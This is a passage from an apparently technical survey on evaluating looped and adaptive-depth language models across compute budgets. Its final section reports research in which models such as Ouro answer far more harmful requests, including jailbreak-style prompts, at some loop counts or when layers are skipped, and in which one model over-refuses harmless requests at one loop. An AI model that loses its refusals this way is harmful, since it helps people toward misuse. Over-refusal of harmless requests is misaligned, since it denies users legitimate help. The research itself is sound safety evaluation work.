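By the same formula, the second pass through a block is worth 0.38 of a new block, the third 0.28 and the fourth 0.23, while each takes as much computation as a new block. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, also favour stopping at two loops, based on training budgets. They argue that training with N loops takes about N times as much computation, so a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model about N times its size.

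By this rule, Ouro-2.6B with four loops should be compared with an ordinary model of 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and 32 loops, with one of 112 billion. The 112 billion figure is too high because only four of Huginn's eight layers repeat. Huginn's 132 layer applications are 16.5 times its number of stored layers, which suggests comparing it with a model of about 58 billion parameters.

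Gao and colleagues compared extra loops with the same number of extra layers and found that the first extra loop helped most. Their mixture-of-experts model, Loopie-20B-A2B, therefore runs each of its 27 layers twice. They compared it with an ordinary 48-layer, 30-billion-parameter model over 800 billion training tokens. Loopie's average score on eight multiple-choice and yes/no tests was lower at first, but passed the larger model's after about 600 billion tokens.

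Gao and colleagues matched the two models on time per training step, though they call the comparison compute-matched. Storing fewer layers freed memory for larger batches, which used the processors more efficiently. With the time saved, they made Loopie wider and slightly deeper. By their rough measure, Loopie does 1.42 times as much computation per token as the ordinary model.

Comparing models at equal training time makes sense for a developer who rents processors by the hour, although the result depends on the hardware and software. This comparison doesn't help a service that pays per token. Loopie also does the extra work when it generates text, and the larger training batches save nothing at that stage.

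### Does equal inference compute ignore memory?

Defenders of looped models often object that comparisons at equal inference compute give these models no credit for storing fewer weights. How much this matters depends on how many requests a machine handles at once. The looped model of Marchenko and colleagues needs about half as much memory as the ordinary model with the same inference compute when serving one request, but saves little when serving many. An 80 GB processor can hold 30 texts of 4,096 tokens at once with the looped model, compared with 28 with the ordinary one. Memory is therefore a good reason to compare models at equal parameter counts if they will run on a phone, but a weak reason if they will run on a busy server.

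A stronger version of the objection is that equal compute makes looping look worse than it is. *SMELT* (2026) points out that holding FLOPs fixed reduces a looped model's parameter count, so the exponent of 0.46 may partly reflect having fewer parameters rather than a flaw in looping. Its experiments match inference FLOPs, stored parameters and key-value cache size simultaneously. This is possible in a mixture-of-experts model, where adding experts adds parameters but hardly any computation.

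In one example, the ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped version is built in four steps:

1. It runs the middle six layers twice, for a total of 18 layer applications.
2. It narrows the vectors to 1,056 numbers, which brings the FLOPs per token back to within about 3% of the ordinary model's.
3. It raises the number of experts per layer to 288, of which each token still uses eight, to restore the lost parameters.
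4. It adjusts the attention heads to keep the cache about the same size.

When trained on the same text, the looped models had a lower loss than the ordinary models at every size tested, up to 54 billion parameters. They needed 6.8 to 18.0% fewer training FLOPs to reach the ordinary models' loss. This is good evidence that looped models usually do worse at equal compute partly because they have fewer parameters.

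The looped models' gain can't be attributed to repetition alone, because they are also narrower and apply more layers. Equal FLOPs don't guarantee equal speed either, since the looped models run 18 layers in sequence instead of 12. And without experts, a developer can't add parameters with as little extra compute as in a model that has them.

### Other uses of the same compute

Matching FLOPs per token can also be too narrow, because an ordinary model could spend the same compute on a longer answer. Loops can also change the length of answers, as they did in Koi-4B. Sukthanker and Cameron therefore count FLOPs over the whole prompt and answer. They propose two tests for a loop added to a trained model. The looped model must first beat a control model trained on the same batches without the loop. It must then beat the best result that an unlooped model can reach with the same inference FLOPs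 or fewer, including the control model with shorter or longer answer limits.

They applied both tests to Qwen3.5 models that ran a quarter of their layers a second time, and averaged accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. The model with 0.8 billion parameters passed both tests, scoring 48.3% against its twin's 44.2% and, at equal FLOPs, 48.0% against 45.1% for the best unlooped result. The larger models failed the first test, scoring 82.3% against 82.7% at 4 billion parameters and 85.9% against 86.5% at 9 billion.

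Giving a simple improvement only to the smallest looped model's twin would have reversed the result. Small models often reason until they hit the token limit and never give an answer. A rule that ends the reasoning 512 tokens before the limit raised the twin from 43.9% to 54.2%, well above the looped model without the rule. When both models used the rule, the looped model led again, by 57.3% to 54.8% at equal FLOPs. A fair comparison therefore needs the same generation settings as well as equal compute.

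The larger models don't seem to have failed because the tests were too easy. On a broader set of five tests, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion one by 7.9 points. Sukthanker and Cameron estimate from this that a loop would have to add about 2.5 points to be worth its computation. In the 4-billion model, it added 0.0 points, plus or minus 1.1.

These loops had little training, at most half a billion tokens. Marchenko and colleagues trained a looped version of Qwen3-1.7B on 60 billion tokens. The looped model beat the original, which was also trained further on the same text, on nine of 11 tests. It lost on all 11 to Qwen3-4B, which had the same additional training and needs about 28% more inference FLOPs per token. More training through the loop may help a model pass the equal-parameter test, but a developer with enough memory would still do better with the larger model.

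### Claims that hold under several conventions

Among models without experts, those with different layers predict text better than those that repeat layers, whether researchers match layers applied, inference FLOPs or training FLOPs. In another example, from Yu and colleagues, a six-layer transformer had a perplexity of 21.48 when it ran its layers once and 19.75 when it ran them four times, while a transformer with 24 different layers reached 16.40. Their Mamba-2 models ranked in the same order. The claim does not extend to mixture-of-experts models, given the results of *SMELT*.

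There is also good evidence that models trained with loops from the start outperform ordinary models of the same size, but there are exceptions. After instruction tuning, the looped model of Marchenko and colleagues scored 39.9% on LAMBADA with four loops, while the ordinary model of the same size scored 50.2%.

The claim that looped models nearly close the gap in reasoning at equal inference compute is less certain. The models nearly tied on GSM8K after training on a mixture that included GSM8K's own practice questions. In the longer experiment, before any such instruction training, the looped model scored 33.8%, while the ordinary model with equal inference compute scored 44.8%, the widest gap among 11 tests. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

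Looped models can still clearly outperform unlooped ones at equal compute on artificial tasks that require many sequential steps. Yu and colleagues tested Mamba-2 models on MANO expressions with 24 arithmetic operations. A model that ran four layers six times solved 99.35% of them, while one with 24 different layers solved 37.45%. The matched tests on ordinary mathematics problems have not shown a comparable advantage.

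The most widely supported claim is that the first extra loop helps the most. It follows from the scaling law at equal depth, and both Gao and colleagues and *SMELT* settled on two loops after trying more. It also holds when the weights stay the same. In the looped model of Marchenko and colleagues, the second loop adds 15.9 points on GSM8K, the third 5.1 and the fourth 1.7.

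## Which protocols replace a score at one fixed budget?

A protocol that replaces a single score must specify which budgets to test, how the model may use each one, and how to summarize the results so that readers can compare them. The most developed recent protocols control how much text a model writes rather than how deep it runs, so they only partly suit models with adaptive computation.

### Anytime and budgeted tests

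*Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an early proposal, tested image classifiers with several exits in two settings. In anytime classification, the network keeps updating its prediction for an image so that it can give an answer whenever computation stops. In budgeted batch classification, the network gets a fixed amount of computation for a whole set of images and can use more of it on the hard ones.

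In an anytime test, something outside the network decides when it stops, so the score depends on how good the predictions are at every depth. In a budgeted test, the score also depends on how good the rule for dividing up the computation is. Running a looped model at each loop count in turn resembles an anytime test, while choosing an exit threshold so that tokens average 2.5 loops resembles a budgeted test.

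### ELUE's margin over a baseline curve

ELUE (Efficient Language Understanding Evaluation) was an attempt to give models that vary their own computation one comparable score. In *Towards Efficient NLP*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) complained that papers usually compared models at a single FLOP count even when performance varied with FLOPs. Papers that compared whole curves often published them only as pictures, so later researchers had to estimate values by eye or repeat the work.

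ELUE covers six datasets, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. It measures efficiency by FLOPs and number of parameters. Liu and colleagues rejected running time because it depends on hardware and software, and layer counts because they don't reflect layer width or input length. But three common programs for counting FLOPs could give different totals for the same transformer, and all three left out some operations, including parts of attention.

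The baseline is ElasticBERT, a 12-layer model trained to make predictions at every layer. Its performance at each of the 12 depths gives 12 points, and interpolating between them gives a baseline p_EB(f) for any number of FLOPs f. A model submitted with n points, each with performance pᵢ at fᵢ FLOPs, receives its average margin over that curve:

ELUE score = (1/n) · Σᵢ [pᵢ − p_EB(fᵢ)]

The final score averages this over the six datasets. Here is an example with invented numbers:

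| FLOPs (billions) | Baseline | Submitted model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| 4 | 80 | 81 | +1 |
| 6 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 8 | 86 | 85 | −1 |

The score is (4 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 1.0. If the developer submitted only the two points that use the least compute, the score would be 2.5. With only the two that use the most, it would be −0.5. The formula weights every point equally, so whoever picks the points can raise or lower the score without changing the model.

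Something similar seems to have affected ELUE's published scores. BERT scored −3.70, apparently an average over versions with 3, 4, 6 and 12 layers. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with a single operating point, scored −2.55. The full 12-layer BERT trails the baseline by about 2.35 points, so BERT would have ranked above DistilBERT if only that version had been counted. A benchmark can prevent this by prescribing the budgets, or by averaging the margin over the whole range of budgets instead of over the submitted points. In the invented example, that average is 0.83.

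ELUE also included an early comparison of adaptive stopping with a fixed depth. ElasticBERT with one early-exit rule scored −0.08, no better than the same network cut off at a fixed layer. With a rule based on prediction entropy, it beat the fixed-depth curve by at most about one point on four of the five datasets where the rule could be used.

### Cumulative scores up to 100 million tokens

The most thorough recent protocol comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plot performance against the total number of tokens a model has used, including its input and its reasoning. Each trajectory (one complete attempt at a task, with all its tool use and revisions) contributes a simple step:

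Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Here sᵢ is the best score that trajectory i reaches, and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. A trajectory that first submits a correct answer after 2 million tokens counts as 0 at every smaller budget and 1 at every larger one. The curve is the average over all trajectories, so a single set of runs up to the token cap also gives the score at every lower budget.

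The main experiment tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the second, it showed whether the answer was correct (or how many points it had earned, on the one benchmark with partial credit), and a fully correct answer ended the attempt.

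Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the text grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary, so attempts could run far past the models' normal length limits. An attempt ended if a separate model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. The researchers also reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, with caps of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

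The table shows how much performance improved between the usual published budget and the Institute's cap, averaged over models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
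| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little in total because its usual budget is already close to the cap, but its score rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath's over that small increase. HealthBench's score barely changed when the budget grew 600-fold. The two large gains are imprecise because they varied between models by nearly as much as the average gain, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. For Humanity's Last Exam, the usual limit counts output tokens while the Institute counts all tokens, which may exaggerate the gain somewhat.

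To judge whether a curve is still rising where the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues calculate the growth rate over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 61.2% at the 10-million cap. Its score is growing at 1.2 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 4 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers call growth weak if this rate is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this rule, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, and so were all ten models on one of the cybersecurity tests.

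On a small benchmark, a single late success can decide whether a curve counts as flat under this rule. FrontierMath's 12 tasks give 60 attempts per model in each feedback condition, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which is a rate of 5.5.

Scores depended on how a model could use its tokens as well as how many it had. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Splitting the largest budget among ten separate attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average on the same benchmark from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the same split raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one long attempt.

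A cumulative curve never falls, because a correct answer still counts if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. The curve therefore shows what a model can find within a budget, which is more than a user would get without some way to recognise the right answer.

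The study recommends reporting capability over a range of budgets and treating the rules on feedback, resubmission and parallel attempts as part of the test. Evaluators comparing generations of models should use the same rules and matched budgets over a wide shared range, because newer models often outperform older ones only at large budgets. Published practice is far from this, as 42 of the 61 papers, model cards, leaderboards and other sources the researchers reviewed stated no token budget.

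### Preset multiples of one answer

An alternative that takes less computation is to test a few standard configurations. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines each configuration by a multiple of B, the token allowance for a single answer. For mathematics and programming, B is 131,072 tokens.

| Configuration | Token cap | What the model does |
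|---|---|---|
| Direct | B | Answers once |
| Parallel@2 | 2B | Writes two answers, and a simple rule picks one |
| Parallel@4 | 4B | Writes three answers, then reads them and picks one |
| Revise@4 | 4B | Answers, criticises the answer and revises it if necessary |

In mathematics, the simple rule is a majority vote. In programming, it is to pick the program that passes more of the examples supplied with the task. When the model acts in an app or a command line, it can't undo its actions, so the parallel versions compare plans and carry out only one.

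Yang and colleagues tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks. The table shows the average change from Direct, in percentage points. Only two of the five models ran Revise@4, and only three ran the parallel versions on command-line tasks.

| Tasks | Parallel@2 | Parallel@4 | Revise@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| App workflows | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
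| Command-line tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

A higher cap doesn't guarantee a higher score. But the large loss in programming came mostly from the model failing to submit anything. It had often written a correct program and then returned no usable choice, which counted as a wrong answer. When the researchers reanalysed the saved programs and kept the first available one in such cases, the 8.6-point loss became a 3.6-point gain with the same amount of computation. Someone reading only the original score would conclude that the extra computation had harmed the model's programming.

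Yang and colleagues warn that their caps are "not matched realized costs". On programming tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost an average of $0.013 per task with Direct, $0.017 with Revise@4 and $0.077 with Parallel@4. Revise@4 and Parallel@4 both have four times Direct's cap, but Revise@4 cost 1.3 times as much as Direct and Parallel@4 cost 5.9 times as much. Parallel@4 can cost more than four times as much because Direct typically leaves much of its allowance unused. On app workflows, MiniMax M2.5's cost fell from $0.094 to $0.002 under Parallel@4, because nearly every attempt failed before the model carried out a plan.

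The caps therefore make the procedure repeatable, but a fair comparison still requires the measured compute beside each score. Yang and colleagues also point out that their configurations don't form a full curve. The configurations differ in method as well as budget, so a line through them would mix the effects of both.

### Cutting one reasoning trace at several budgets

If a tester generates new answers at every budget, chance differences between the answers can hide the effect of the budget. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Complexity*, avoid this by generating one reasoning trace of up to 16,000 tokens per problem. They cut each trace at budgets from 1,000 tokens upwards and ask the model to answer from the part that remains.

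Suppose a model gets about half of 100 problems right. The difference between two independent runs can have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If lengthening the same trace changes the outcome on only ten problems, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. Reusing a trace doesn't remove the noise from sampling it in the first place, and an unlucky trace lowers the whole curve.

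Cutting a trace also measures only what a model can answer when interrupted without warning, which is narrower than its performance at a budget. A model told in advance of a 2,000-token limit might skip its introductory remarks or choose a shorter method.

*RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for models that process audio, uses only the answers from the original test. At a given budget, it counts a response only if the response is correct and its reasoning fits within that budget. A model therefore gets no credit if it had already reached the correct answer but was still checking it when the budget ran out.

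### From tokens to depth

The Institute's protocol, the preset multiples and trace-cutting all control how many tokens a model writes, but not how many layers or loops each token goes through.

A tester can still use several parts of these protocols, such as reporting a range of depths, stating the stopping rule and comparing models over a shared range. The growth rate can also be calculated for loops. For the Huginn checkpoint tested on HellaSwag, it is about 20 points per tenfold increase in loops between 8 and 16 loops, but only 1.8 between 16 and 32.

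A looped model needs a separate set of generated answers at each depth, whereas one set of attempts at the largest token cap can supply a whole cumulative curve. An attempt capped at 10 million tokens contains everything the model would have done under a 5-million cap, if it wasn't told the limit. But a four-loop answer doesn't contain the two-loop answer, because the model may choose different tokens from the start. Likelihood scoring can be an exception because the text is fixed, so one deep pass may supply a prediction after every loop. This doesn't work for models such as Koi-4B, where each loop's computation depends on the total number planned.

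A cumulative score would also hide any drop in performance from extra depth. Ouro's scores fall when it runs more than the four loops it was trained with, but a curve that kept the best result so far would stay flat.

Plotting a curve is harder for models with a stopping rule, because the compute they use is known only after the test. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study of reasoning in different languages, addresses the same problem for token use. It plots accuracy against the token budget the tester assigned and reports the number of tokens actually used as a separate outcome. It rules out calculating accuracy only among the answers that happened to use few tokens.

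For example, suppose a model stops early on 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 of them right, then runs deeper on the other 40 and gets 20 right. Its accuracy on the early answers is 90%, but it wouldn't necessarily score 90% if it stopped early on every question, because it stopped early on the questions that were easy for it. It answered 54% of all the questions both correctly and early. The point to plot for this threshold is the overall accuracy, 74%, against the average computation over all 100 questions.

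### A grid of loops and tokens

A model that can vary both its depth and the length of its reasoning needs a score for each combination. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a score as a function of a budget with a declared unit, and requires separate reporting for resources that don't share a unit. Loops and tokens can share a unit because both add layer applications.

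For Koi-4B, a small grid would involve these maximum numbers of layer applications per answer:

| Loops | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208,000 | 416,000 | 832,000 |
| 2 | 304,000 | 608,000 | 1,216,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 4 | 496,000 | 992,000 | 1,984,000 |

Three loops with 4,000 tokens take about as many layer applications as one loop with 8,000. Comparing those two cells would show whether depth or written reasoning makes better use of the same computation. Comparing the cells in a row or column would show how much increasing one resource helps when the other stays fixed.

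*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) comes close to such a grid. Its model, LOTUS, reasons in extra positions that hold vectors instead of words. The researchers took a model trained with six loops and 25 positions per reasoning step, and varied each setting at test time while holding the other fixed. This covers only one row and one column, so the results don't establish whether extra loops help less when the model has more positions. Raising the number of positions from 1 to 50 increased reasoning time only from 111 to 141 milliseconds, because the model processes positions in parallel, whereas loops have to run one after another.

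The grid should record how many tokens the model wrote in each cell. Koi-4B writes about a third fewer tokens at four loops than at one, but *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) finds no consistent shift towards shorter answers when it compares the reasoning versions of Ouro at four, six and eight loops. The results may differ because Koi-4B ran at loop counts it was trained on, while six and eight loops are more than Ouro was trained on.

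A column for scores without written reasoning also helps. *LoopRPT* (2026), which describes a training method for looped models, tested Ouro on GSM8K without worked examples and with instructions to answer directly. Ouro-1.4B scored 29.9% and Ouro-2.6B scored 41.3%. The smaller model scored about 78% with written reasoning in the cache experiment described earlier. The set-ups differ, but most of that gap probably comes from the written steps, not the loops. The training method raised the larger model's direct-answer score to 67.3% and left its MMLU score almost unchanged, so this column can also reveal improvements in what a model works out internally.

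### Objections to testing at many budgets

Measuring a full curve can take a lot of compute. On SWE-Bench Pro, the Institute's protocol allows up to 100 × 5 × 30 million = 15 billion tokens per model in each feedback condition. Testers can limit the compute for a depth curve by doubling the depth at each setting. Running Huginn at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 loops takes only 2.1 times as many layer applications as running it at 32 loops alone, if the answers have the same length. For Koi-4B at all four loop counts, the figure is 3.2 times, allowing for the change in answer length. A tester without enough compute for this could run the full benchmark at one depth and a random sample of the questions at the others, and could state the budget behind an existing score without any new runs.

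More settings also give developers more chances to tune on the test. Liu and colleagues found GLUE, the standard language benchmark of the time, unsuitable for models with many operating points because it limited the number of submissions to prevent overfitting. A benchmark can instead limit the number of whole curves submitted, with all settings fixed beforehand. Yang and colleagues went further by drawing and sealing their 350 tasks before any test run and excluding every task that a model had seen during development. Feedback leaks information about the hidden answers more directly. The Institute therefore removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because a model with repeated attempts could guess its way to the right option.

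Another complaint is that curves can cross and so give no ranking. In experiments by Marchenko and colleagues, for example, a looped model scores 60.7% on GSM8K with one loop, below the 69.1% of the ordinary model with the same number of parameters. With two loops, it scores 76.5%. An operator limited to 24 layers per token should choose the ordinary model and one who can run 48 should choose the looped one, so a single ranking would be wrong for one of them.

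However, some crossings are only noise. On MATH500, the looped model scores 63.6% with three loops and 63.2% with four, and the larger ordinary model also scores 63.6%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the differences are too small to rank the three results.

Closed models are the hardest to evaluate. Wu and colleagues could test only models with public weights, because most closed models show only part or a summary of their reasoning, so testers can't cut the full reasoning at a chosen length. Depth is even harder to measure, since a provider's bill usually lists tokens but outsiders can't reliably determine how many loops or layers each token used. Testers can still plot scores against price or response time at whatever effort settings the provider offers, but both also depend on the provider's margins and server load, and a change in depth between two tests might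 go unnoticed. Plotting scores against actual compute requires the developer's cooperation.

### What each summary number loses

Leaderboards need a few numbers per model, but condensing a curve of scores across budgets always loses information. For example, suppose Model A scores 60% at budgets of 1, 10 and 100 units, while Model B scores 40%, 60% and 80%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | What it loses |
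|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, ordinary axis | 60 | 68 | Nearly everything about small budgets |
| Area under the curve, logarithmic axis | 60 | 60 | Where each model is strong |
| Average margin over Model A | 0 | 0 | The same, and it depends on the points chosen |
| Best achievable score | 60 | 80 | The cost of reaching it |
| Scores at stated budgets | 60, 60, 60 | 40, 60, 80 | Anything between or beyond those budgets |

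The areas are averages over the budget range. On a linear axis, budgets from 10 to 100 units make up 91% of the range, so Model B wins. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase counts equally and the models tie. Wu and colleagues use the logarithmic version to keep large budgets from dominating, but they use it to rank tasks by difficulty rather than models by quality.

The area under a curve also depends on where the range ends. *Efficient Omni-modal Large Language Model Inference via Per-Query Modality Selection* (2026), on models that decide whether a question requires them to process video, uses the same compute range for all methods. If a method's curve stops before the end of the range, the paper extends it horizontally at its last accuracy. That is reasonable if an operator can keep the setting that uses less compute. It would be misleading as a prediction of a looped model's accuracy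 at higher loop counts, where accuracy may fall.

The same study also reports how much compute a method saves while matching the accuracy of the setting that uses the most compute. Operators can use such a figure directly, but it applies only to the test that produced it. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*, built a controller that chooses how many answers a model should sample for each question. It used 10.8% fewer samples than always sampling eight on one mathematics benchmark and 1.4% fewer on another, with the same model and little change in accuracy.

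Measures based on the best score so far can make a model look strong even when its scores fall as the budget grows. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such measure, the Anytime Index, which is the area under a curve where each point is the highest score at that budget or any smaller one. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B on AIME 2024, the index is 54.4, but the average score over all the budgets is 43.9% and the score at the largest budget is 32.0%. The index does not show that the model got worse when it had more of its reasoning to work from. A user could get the higher figure only by knowing in advance where to stop.

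McFadyen and colleagues describe each curve with three numbers: the score at the cap, the budget at which success first exceeds 5%, and the average gain for each tenfold increase in budget after that. This separates models that start succeeding at small budgets from models that keep improving as the budget grows. But the score at the cap is cumulative, so a tester varying depth would have to replace it with the actual score at the largest loop count.

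Reporting scores at a few budgets fixed in advance usually preserves the most important information, because readers can pick the budget closest to their own use and see where one model overtakes another or where scores decline. Each score should be reported with the compute actually used, and at least one budget should lie beyond the expected range of use.

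## What does this change for tests of dangerous capabilities?

Developers and governments test for dangerous capabilities to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Product comparisons measure a model at a typical compute budget, but these tests need to cover what it could do for someone willing to use more. A low score at one depth can't rule out a dangerous capability, because the same weights may do better at another depth. Depth can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests.

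### Scores as lower bounds

Suppose a model solves a share s(b) of a test's tasks at budget b. A user who can afford any budget up to B can choose the best setting within that range, and so can reach

C(B) = the highest s(b) for any b up to B

Apart from sampling error, every measured score is a lower bound on C(B). Koi-4B, for instance, solved 12.1% of command-line tasks with one loop and 28.0% with four. If a developer had decided to add safeguards to any model that scored above 20%, a one-loop test would not have triggered them for Koi-4B.

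This is why safety testers put so much work into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities", partly to avoid underestimating them.

The share of harmful requests that a model answers at one depth is also a lower bound on the highest share it answers at any depth. But the model may refuse least often at a different depth from the one where it is most capable, so a tester can't rely on running it at maximum depth to find both.

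### Harmful answers at different loop counts

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced Ouro, includes a safety test at one to eight loops. The researchers used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests in 11 prohibited categories, and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Harmfulness fell as the loop count rose, even beyond the four loops used in training. With four loops, the reasoning version with 1.4 billion parameters received the worst grade on 0.9% of requests (about three answers), and the version with 2.6 billion received it on 0.3% (about one). The paper shows the results at other loop counts only in a chart.

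Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied the same question from the operator's side, testing what happens if a service cuts the loop count to save money. They gave Ouro 260 harmful and 200 harmless requests. They removed garbled text, which a judge can mistake for real help, and then had another model judge the answers. The table shows the results for Ouro's two reasoning versions.

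| Model | Loops | Harmful requests answered | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 62.2% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| | 2 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 69.2% |
| | 3 | 5.4% | 85.7% | 7.2% | 79.2% |
| | 4 | 3.8% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 34.4% | 59.6% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| | 2 | 5.4% | 86.2% | 6.1% | 78.3% |
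| | 3 | 3.8% | 88.1% | 6.5% | 78.3% |
| | 4 | 3.5% | 88.5% | 5.0% | 80.0% |

With half its loops, the smaller model keeps 89% of its accuracy on GSM8K but answers more than five times as many harmful requests. An operator who checked only the mathematics score would probably accept the change. Halving the larger model's loops to two hardly changes its results, so the size of the effect depends on the model. The smaller model's one-loop figures are less reliable than the rest because only 98 of its 260 answers to harmful requests were coherent enough to count.

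Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusals disappear faster than general ability. To compare the two, they use the refusal gap:

refusal gap = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

The refusal gap is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. At one loop, the gap shrank proportionally more than GSM8K accuracy in all three Ouro models the researchers compared, but the difference was statistically clear only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. A control experiment supports the idea that this pattern is specific to loops. When the researchers removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary transformer, it kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its GSM8K accuracy.

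The two papers also differ on the cause. The Ouro paper plotted the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless questions, found that the two groups moved further apart with each loop, and suggested that shallow models answer harmful questions because they struggle to recognise them. Azizi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vectors, and it separated the two kinds of request almost as well after one loop as after four. These findings can both be true, because a plot of the largest differences between vectors can miss a smaller one that a classifier finds. The classifier result shows that the information is present after one loop, so a model that fails to refuse at that depth may still have an internal sign of harm.

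### Evidence that deeper is not always safer

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested Ouro on four sets of harmful requests, two of which Azizi and colleagues had also drawn on. The two studies give different pictures of the same released model, Ouro-1.4B without the extra reasoning training:

| Loops | Harmful requests answered, Azizi and colleagues' test | Harmful requests answered, Wang and colleagues' test |
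|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 23.6% | 39.3% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 24.4% |

The studies used different judges and different mixtures of requests, and only the first removed garbled answers. In the second, harmful answers peaked at two loops, and four loops were hardly safer than one. Ouro-2.6B, however, gave the fewest harmful answers at two loops (21.7%) and more at four (28.3%). With prompts written to get around refusals, both models gave harmful answers more often at four loops than at one. More loops therefore make Ouro safer on some tests but not others.

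Safety training can also leave a model that answers fewer harmful requests as loops are added, then more. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on safety examples at four loops, it answered 37.2% of plain harmful requests at one loop, 9.0% at two, 6.9% at three and 31.9% at four. A test at only two or three loops would have missed most of the problem. Part of the rise at four loops may come from the scoring, because the training teaches the model to outline an answer before checking whether it is safe. In one published example, the judge counted an answer as harmful although it ended in a refusal. That example came from an Ouro-2.6B model that had the same training plus a further round.

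Safety training at several depths seems to help a model stay safe when it runs fewer loops. Azizi and colleagues gave Huginn standard safety training, applied only to its last loop, and it then answered 3.1% of harmful requests at 32 loops but 19.4% at four. When they instead picked the loop count at random for each training example, Huginn answered at most 4.0% at every depth they tested. Training Ouro-1.4B this way left its full-depth accuracy on GSM8K at 78.3%, the same as before safety training. At one loop, however, Ouro-1.4B still refused 58.5% of harmless requests, so its safety at that depth came partly from refusing requests of all kinds.

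### Refusals under layer skipping

Models that skip computation for some tokens are affected too, not only looped models. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary 32-layer model, with DiffSkip and FlexiDepth, two versions of it that skip computation in this way. On harmful requests from the WildJailbreak set, the full model gave harmful answers 8.3% of the time, DiffSkip 31.3% and FlexiDepth 41.7%. Ordinary benchmarks gave little warning of this. FlexiDepth scored 65.5% on MMLU, against 67.0% for the full model, and 65.7% on GSM8K, against 70.4%.

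FlexiDepth adds trained parts to the model, and these might have weakened its refusals even if the model skipped no layers. To check, Li and Harris made the same FlexiDepth checkpoint run the layers it would have skipped, first while it processed the prompt, then while it generated the answer, and then during both.

| When the model runs every layer | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
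|---|---|---|
| Never | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
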